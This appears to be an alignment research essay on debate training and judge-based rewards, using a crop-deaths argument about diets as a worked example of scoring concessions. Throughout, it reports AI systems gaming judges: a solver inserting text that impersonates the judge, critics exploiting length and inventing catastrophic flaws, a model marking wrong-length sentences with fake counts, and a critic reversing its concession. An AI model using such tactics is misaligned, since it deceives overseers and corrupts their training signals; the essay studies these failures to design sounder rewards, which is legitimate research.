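The judge's agreement with people on human-written arguments therefore didn't show what it would reward in the model's arguments. One likely reason is that the two sets vary in different ways. People differ in how clearly they write, so a judge can distinguish their arguments by rhetoric. Eight arguments by one fluent model are probably all clear, so the judge has to distinguish them by something else. A trainer needs to check how the judge chooses among the model's own arguments, and keep checking as training changes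 them.

The model used fewer concessive words even though the reward correlated highly with dialectic, the heading that seems closest to fair conduct because it covers acceptability and counterarguments. Under this heading, the judge is asked whether an argument rebuts objections, not whether it admits sound ones, so an answer can state an objection only to dismiss it and still do well. The correlation may also exaggerate how carefully the judge considered counterarguments, because the judge chose the winner for dialectic and the overall winner in the same response, and a single general impression could have decided both.

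Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The judge's preferences may have been a fair sign of quality when nobody was trying to satisfy them. Training then rewarded whatever matched those preferences, and using the word "must" was easier to learn than better judgement.

Because the model judged itself, training also changed the judge. When it reached a decision on the human arguments, it agreed with people about as often as before, but it left 47.3% of pairs undecided, up from 33.5%, mostly because its preference depended more often on the order of the two arguments. This happened even though the model had become more consistent when answering ambiguous dilemmas. A trainer who uses one model as both debater and judge can't assume that training will improve its judging, or even leave it unchanged.

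### A reward for quality and a reward for conceding

The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once, so their margins of error don't cover variation between runs. No run used a separate, fixed judge, so the register may come from self-judging, from rewarding argument quality in general, or from both. No people read the trained model's arguments, so nobody knows whether human readers would have found them better.

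More importantly for AI debate, the study rewarded general quality. The model never faced an opponent's objections and got no specific reward for conceding sound ones. The study shows that a model can learn a style of arguing without gaining better judgement, but it doesn't show that rewarding concessions would fail. A judge can check the transcript to see whether debater A has withdrawn the claim that plant diets kill no animals, which is a narrower question than whether A has argued well.

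Still, a concession reward could go wrong in the same way. If the judge tends to recognise a concession by "although" or "you're right", those phrases will probably spread as "must" did. The trainer then couldn't tell from counting them whether A has become more responsive to sound objections. To find out, the trainer could measure concession discrimination before and after training, using objections that the reward had never covered.

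### Early evidence for training debaters

In a debate, the opponent can point out a confident bluff, which no one could do in the moral tournament. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can help a judge. Two copies of Llama 3 8B argued for opposing answers to hard questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer, and the researchers used the answer key to set up the debates and measure accuracy.

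The judge was four percentage points more accurate on debates between fully trained models than on debates between models that had only imitated earlier transcripts. When the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy didn't improve. The trained debaters also used 96% more quoted words, while the models trained alone seemed to quote less and nearly always repeated their earlier quotations in their second speech. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have led the debaters to use more evidence, which changed the substance of their arguments as well as the style.

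Arnesen and colleagues also tried a second judge, GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the models trained alone. This suggests that the debaters hadn't merely learned one judge's quirks. They may have learned quirks that both OpenAI models share, but the gain in accuracy suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

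However, the debates showed little sign that replying to an opponent mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two opposing cases written independently. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, were as useful as debates with two. A concession is a reply, so these results give no reason to think that the judge would have used one. The debaters were small models, though, and may have replied too badly to help.

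### What an opponent prevented

The stronger evidence comes from the 2026 paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The researchers had an answer key, but they kept it out of debate training and used it only for measurement.

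The solver first trained without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the missing critic, such as an announcement that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

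With a critic, the solver stopped doing this, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key was the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The gain of two points is small, but the solver's accuracy then held steady instead of falling. That matters a great deal for moral questions, which have no answer key, because a trainer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

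In the same paper, the researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions at a time and rewarding the one it preferred. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than one that assessed each solution separately, because pairwise comparison trained it more efficiently to satisfy the judge's preferences, including those unrelated to correctness. If moral arguments work similarly, a moral tournament that compares A's concession with seven other ways of conceding may mainly teach A which one sounds best.

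Ways of exploiting a judge also generalise easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of their training problems, a solver rewarded from the answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for a solver rewarded by the judge. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. This fits the moral tournament, where the same register earned rewards under five frameworks. Saying "B raises a fair objection" could please a judge in a debate about meat, euthanasia or tax, but checking whether the objection is fair takes different work each time.

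### What the critic learned

The critic's behaviour was much less encouraging. When its critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge.

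In its accompanying post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team reports that even the restricted critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions had catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The team accepts that the critic may lie because, as in the 2018 proposal, only the opening answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

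This makes sense if the trainer only wants a better first answer. It is less suitable when a person will read the debate to decide whether eating meat is wrong, since a critic who always denies sound points will mislead that reader. The experiment supports debate training only as a way to improve A's opening argument, not as a way to produce an honest exchange between A and B.

One smaller experiment in the paper comes closer to a concession reward. The researchers kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, so the critic had to support correct solutions as well as attack incorrect ones. It improved slowly. The same kind of critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded only for that, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to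 change. Debaters rewarded for honest concessions could likewise learn to recognise sound objections long before the judge responds to what they say.

The paper also discusses a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In a version where the critic spoke last, it learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its last. The judge, a small Llama model, increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic's early agreement looked like a concession but left it free to reverse its position, and a trainer who rewarded concessions as they occurred would have rewarded it. The experiment measured accuracy against an answer key, and the paper presents the results, which come from a single training run, as an illustration.

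### Whether the critic has to be trained

A critic that never learns to win at all costs may concede more readily, so it matters whether training the critic is necessary. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, investigated this in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes several answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge likes best. If the judge ranks a pool of $N$ answers from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), and the experimenter draws $n$ of them at random with replacement, the probability of keeping the answer ranked $r$ is

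$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With ten draws, with replacement, from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, $n$, selects more strongly for what the judge prefers without changing the model itself.

The group used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters and a weaker Qwen model as the judge, on 28 coding problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles whose answers a program could check. Selecting the judge's preferred answers lowered accuracy on the coding problems but raised it by about 20 points on the visual puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy on coding problems and proofs, but selecting the most persuasive critiques made no significant difference compared with using ordinary ones.

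If this holds in training, a trainer could leave the critic as it is and avoid rewarding it for refusing to concede. The Google DeepMind team concluded the opposite, because in their preliminary experiments a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to having no critic, or worse. Their evidence comes from actual training, which gives a solver many steps to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, while best-of-$n$ sampling can only choose among answers the model already produces. But they report few details, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its own sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

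Training models to debate has not always worked. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in another form of debate on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards carefully to fit the theory but still report misaligned incentives. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still called it an open challenge to prevent debaters from exploiting the judge.

All of these debate experiments used tasks with answer keys, even when the key wasn't used for the reward. The Google DeepMind team says that results may differ on questions of value, because a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound ones. For such questions, the team suggests using a stronger model in place of the answer key, which could show whether a debater had learned to exploit a weak judge. But if the stronger model also scores arguments higher for saying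 "must" or "you're right", this check will miss that habit.

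## Which scoring rules are hard to satisfy by style alone?

A judge who gives A credit for saying "you're right" is treating the phrase as a sign that A takes sound objections seriously, which the judge can't see directly. Economists have studied when such signs can be trusted. In Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model, employers can't see a job applicant's ability but can see whether the applicant has a degree. Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay by 5, and getting one costs an able worker the equivalent of 3 and a less able worker the equivalent of 7. Only able workers gain by getting a degree, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if it teaches nothing useful.

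The same reasoning applies to a debater's conduct. Let $k_H$ be what some piece of conduct costs an honest debater, $k_D$ what it costs a debater that will say anything to win, and $c$ the credit for it. The conduct tells them apart only if

$$k_H < c < k_D.$$

Honest and dishonest debaters can both say "You raise an excellent point" with almost no effect on their case, so a trainer who rewards the phrase will get it from both. The reward has to go to concessions that would weaken a dishonest debater's case, such as giving up a false premise it would otherwise use again.

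A signal can stop being informative once it becomes easy to produce, as happened with written job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for coding jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

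In April 2023, a jobs website launched a tool that wrote tailored cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell them from the others. An honest debater's courtesy would likewise lose its value if judges couldn't tell it from imitation. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on past jobs instead, and several of the rules below are similarly based on what a debater does over time. These rules are proposals, and most of the evidence for or against them comes from tasks other than AI debate.

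### Planted objections

A trainer can write objections already known to be sound or unsound and have B present them. Suppose half are sound, and A gains 1 point for conceding a sound objection and loses 1 for conceding an unsound one. A's average score per objection is then half its concession discrimination, which is the rate at which it concedes sound objections minus the rate at which it concedes unsound ones. If A politely concedes everything, its average score is zero.

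Sound and unsound objections should look alike, so that A can't tell them apart by their tone. For example, B might make the sound objection, "Growing crops kills animals, so people who live on plants don't eat without killing." In another debate, B might say, "A hectare of wheat kills more animals than a hectare of pasture, so a plant diet kills more animals than beef." Even if the first half is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it takes less land to feed people on plants.

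The trainer can also get the labels wrong. Fischer and Lamey (2018), in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, examined two estimates of how many animals crop farming kills. One is 15 per hectare per year, from studies of mice in grain fields and rats in Hawaiian sugarcane. The other is 100 mice per hectare in Australia, where farmers poison about 80% of at least 500 mice per hectare in a plague every four years. Averaging the two and multiplying by the harvested cropland in the United States gives

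$$\frac{15 + 100}{2} \times 127.5 \text{ million} \approx 7.3 \text{ billion}$$

animals a year, not far below the 9 billion or so chickens slaughtered there for meat. A trainer who stopped reading at this point might mark an objection based on the figure as sound. But Hawaii no longer grows sugarcane industrially, and a study in Argentina found that mice had mostly moved to the edges of the fields after the harvest. Anthropocene Magazine (2018) quotes Fischer and Lamey's verdict that the estimate "is clearly too high".

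A debater could game this rule by learning to recognise planted objections, perhaps because they always have a tidy answer. It could also learn to concede only checkable facts. But the trainer can't replace the test by asking A how it would respond. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between what models said they would do, when asked directly, and what they did. Ma and colleagues' comparison of evidence with bare pressure is similar to the planted-objection test, but it used factual questions and had no opposing debater.

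### Concessions that bind

A commitment store makes a dishonest debater lose more by conceding than an honest one does. An honest debater that concedes the point about crops would have dropped its original premise anyway, but a dishonest one gives up an argument that might have persuaded the judge. The dishonest debater can limit this loss by conceding something vague, such as "farming has downsides", or a point that its case never needed.

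The penalty for breaking a concession should be based on the debate record, not the judge's general impression. When Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts on full debates with verdicts on the opening statements alone, the two agreed on 94% to 99% of questions, depending on the judge. Rebuttals therefore rarely changed the verdict, so a judge may not notice that a debater has withdrawn a premise and then reused it. Weaker judges also checked less often, and some of their checks were rationalisations or made up. But even judges that were poor at solving problems could verify well when the transcript gave them something definite to check, and a list of the premises a debater has withdrawn would give them that.

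Repetition may still help a dishonest debater. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that model judges debating each other may organise the discussion around an argument that one of them made early and kept repeating. If the same is true here, a premise that A withdraws in its last speech has already had most of its effect on the judge. The trainer could remind the judge of every withdrawal just before the verdict.

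### The same debater on both sides

A trainer can have the same model defend eating meat in one debate and oppose it in another. Its emphasis will change, but its factual claims shouldn't. If animal deaths from crop farming are negligible in its case against meat and enormous in its case for meat, at least one of those claims is wrong.

This rule catches concessions that depend on which side the model is defending, but it misses a model that makes the same mistake or concedes every objection on both sides. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would have hidden the faults of their trained model, because it became more consistent without judging any better. A model could also pass by being so vague about crops that its two accounts can't conflict, so the trainer should ask for a definite claim.

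The check works best on facts and logic. A debater may have to argue from a moral premise that it would reject if it were defending the other side, and that isn't dishonest if everyone knows the sides are assigned. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) separates which ethical framework a model should adopt from whether it applies one framework coherently. A trainer can use the same distinction and check only that A accepts what each premise implies while defending it.

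### Restatements that holders grade

Meat-eaters could grade debater A's account of their view blind, as people did in the experiment by Brand and colleagues, and then question A, a step that experiment didn't include. A courteous account would earn no points if it were wrong. By Spence's argument, though, this is a weak test of honesty, because a language model can imitate a meat-eater with almost no effort. Follow-up questions make the imitation harder, but they too mainly test how well A knows the view.

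### Removing the polish before scoring

Model judges often prefer polished writing even when it adds nothing. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown headings, bullet points and bold type. The formatted answer's share of verdicts exceeded the plain one's by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. These are older models, but newer ones can have similar weaknesses.

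Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, varied the wording and the substance of 600 scientific ideas. When a strong idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language, four general-purpose judges gave the strong idea a higher score in only 55% of pairs on average, with ties counted as failures. The rate ranged from about 12% for Llama 3.1 8B to 90% for Qwen3.5 4B. Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style raised the average only to 57%. It helped the larger Qwen model but made the smaller one worse.

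A trainer could have another model rewrite both debaters' speeches in the same plain prose before scoring, instead of warning the judge about style. Some evidence supports this. Human checkers found that plain rewrites preserved the substance of the scientific ideas in 95% of 40 pairs. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting two models' answers in the same style reduced judges' preference for their own answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured bias fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. However, some of the bias remained, and the new style was designed to be attractive, not plain.

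Rewriting can remove more from a moral argument than from a scientific idea. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them. The instructions forbid the first person and hedges such as "may", and a stricter version also forbids comparisons. Applied to a debate, they could remove "I withdraw my premise" and turn "a plant diet may kill fewer animals than beef" into a flat statement about plant diets. A rewritten debate has to preserve who conceded what and how sure they were.

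The rewriter might also repair a weak argument while tidying it up, which would hide A's failure to make it properly. And A can still mislead in plain prose through its choice of examples or its omissions.

The trainer then needs to check that the judge can still tell good arguments from bad ones. In one condition of Ji and colleagues' experiment, style had almost no effect on a model trained to review scientific papers, but the model also never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one.

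### Setting a minimum, or only measuring

If conduct earns a bonus, A can keep adding courtesies to increase its reward. A trainer could instead require a minimum score, $\tau$, and pay nothing for exceeding it:

$$r_A = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } c_A \ge \tau,\\ -1 & \text{if } c_A < \tau. \end{cases}$$

Debater A gets the usual reward for the verdict if its conduct is good enough, and the reward for losing if it isn't. Once A meets that standard, being more polite doesn't increase its reward unless it sways the judge. If debater B's reward follows the same rule, based on B's own conduct, B can't gain by making A's conduct look bad.

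The minimum should cover definite failures, such as misquoting B or reusing a withdrawn premise. If it only requires A to acknowledge an objection, A will do that once and move on. A high minimum can stall training, because if every debater fails, all receive −1 and the algorithm has no better behaviour to reinforce. The trainer could start with a low minimum and raise it later. Even then, A has no reason to concede more than the minimum requires, so this rule prevents bad conduct better than it encourages good conduct.

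A more cautious trainer could measure conduct without rewarding it. On a moral question, planted objections could then serve the same purpose as the answer key in the Google DeepMind debate experiment. A debater can't learn to game a test that never affects its reward, so a good score would be stronger evidence of good conduct.

The trainer can easily lose that protection by using the conduct score to choose between models. If the trainer runs the training twenty times and keeps the model with the best conduct score, that model may have won partly by using phrases that the test happens to score highly. The trainer would need to test it on new objections to find out. If the trainer only measures conduct, A also keeps whatever habits it learned from being trained on the verdict, including a reluctance to concede.

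### Paying for admissions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way of rewarding admissions that OpenAI has tried. A model first answers a request, then writes a separate report, called a confession, listing the instructions the answer should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

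This is consistent with the signalling argument. A model gives up nothing by making an admission, but a false report lowers its expected reward if the grader is more likely to reject it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a grader that a false report can fool half the time. Honesty still earns more on average if the grader accepts an honest admission more than half the time. Barak, Wu and colleagues expect this to be common, because a model that admits cheating can point to the evidence, while a model that denies it has to make the denial convincing.

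In one experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly missed these failures. The same weak grader also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

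Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all its answers, including those where it didn't misbehave. If it misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess in more than a fifth of those cases. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. In a later run, confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why. A debater could similarly grant a point without saying how that point affects its own case.

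To use this method in a debate, a trainer could ask A after each speech which of B's objections it considers sound. If A privately accepted the point about crops but denied it in its speech, the trainer would know that A was bluffing. The judge shouldn't see A's answers before the verdict, or A would have a reason to hide the admission. So the method can reveal a dishonest debater without making the debate more honest for the judge.

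Scoring A's report on which of B's objections are sound also works better for admissions than for denials. A LessWrong critic commenting on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* points out that "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the original answer. If A reports that none of B's objections is sound, the grader has to assess them all.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits it hadn't been trained to have. It did so on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A trainer would need to include unsound objections in debates to detect unwarranted concessions.

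Training a model to confess could also change how it debates, because both tasks use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't affect the answers.

### The crop-deaths exchange, scored twice

Suppose A has argued that eating only plants kills no animals. B makes two planted objections. The sound one is that growing crops kills animals. The other is that American crop farming kills 7.3 billion animals a year, so a plant diet kills almost as many animals as a diet with meat. This is unsound because the figure, even if it were right, covers all harvested cropland, including land that grows feed for farm animals.

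Two different debaters take A's part. The polished debater replies:

- "That is an excellent point, and you are right that farming has costs. You see eating meat as an ordinary part of life, and you find it unfair when people who live on bread and beans claim to have clean hands. The best case for your side may be cattle on open grassland, which need no ploughing. I accept your figure of 7.3 billion too. But people who choose plants can still sit down to a meal that no animal died for."

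The plain debater replies:

- "Growing crops kills animals. My premise was false and I withdraw it. I now claim only that a plant diet kills fewer animals than a diet with meat. Your figure doesn't show otherwise, because it includes land that grows feed for farm animals."

A simple rubric gives one point for each kind of good conduct. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Simple rubric | Polished | Plain |
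|---|---|---|
| Makes a concession | 1 | 1 |
| Restates B's view courteously | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a steelman | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

Before applying the stricter rules, the trainer has both replies rewritten in plain prose. The plain reply hardly changes. The polished reply becomes: "Farming has costs. Meat-eaters see meat as ordinary and think vegans' claims of innocence are unfair. Cattle on grassland may need no ploughing. A accepts that crop farming kills 7.3 billion animals a year. People who live on plants eat meals that no animal died for." Its last two sentences plainly conflict.

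The trainer also has both debaters give a closing speech, defend eating meat in a second debate, and write an account of why people eat meat. A panel of meat-eaters grades the accounts.

| Stricter rules | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes the sound objection and says what it withdraws | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects the unsound objection | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps to its concessions in the closing speech | 0 | 1 |
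| Gives the same facts about crops when defending meat | 0 | 1 |
| Gives an account that meat-eaters accept, and answers their questions | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

The polished debater deserves its point for describing meat-eaters well, and it was right to bring up cattle on grassland. The plain debater ignored the cattle, although they may be the best argument against its new claim. But the polished debater never answered that argument either, and it ended by repeating a premise that B had refuted. Under a three-point minimum, it would receive −1 even if the judge preferred its case.

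After enough training, the polished debater might learn to withdraw false premises and reject bad figures whenever the trainer could check. It would then behave honestly about crops, whatever its reasons, but it could still mislead the judge about grass-fed cattle, because the trainer has no reliable figures on them and so can't plant an objection.
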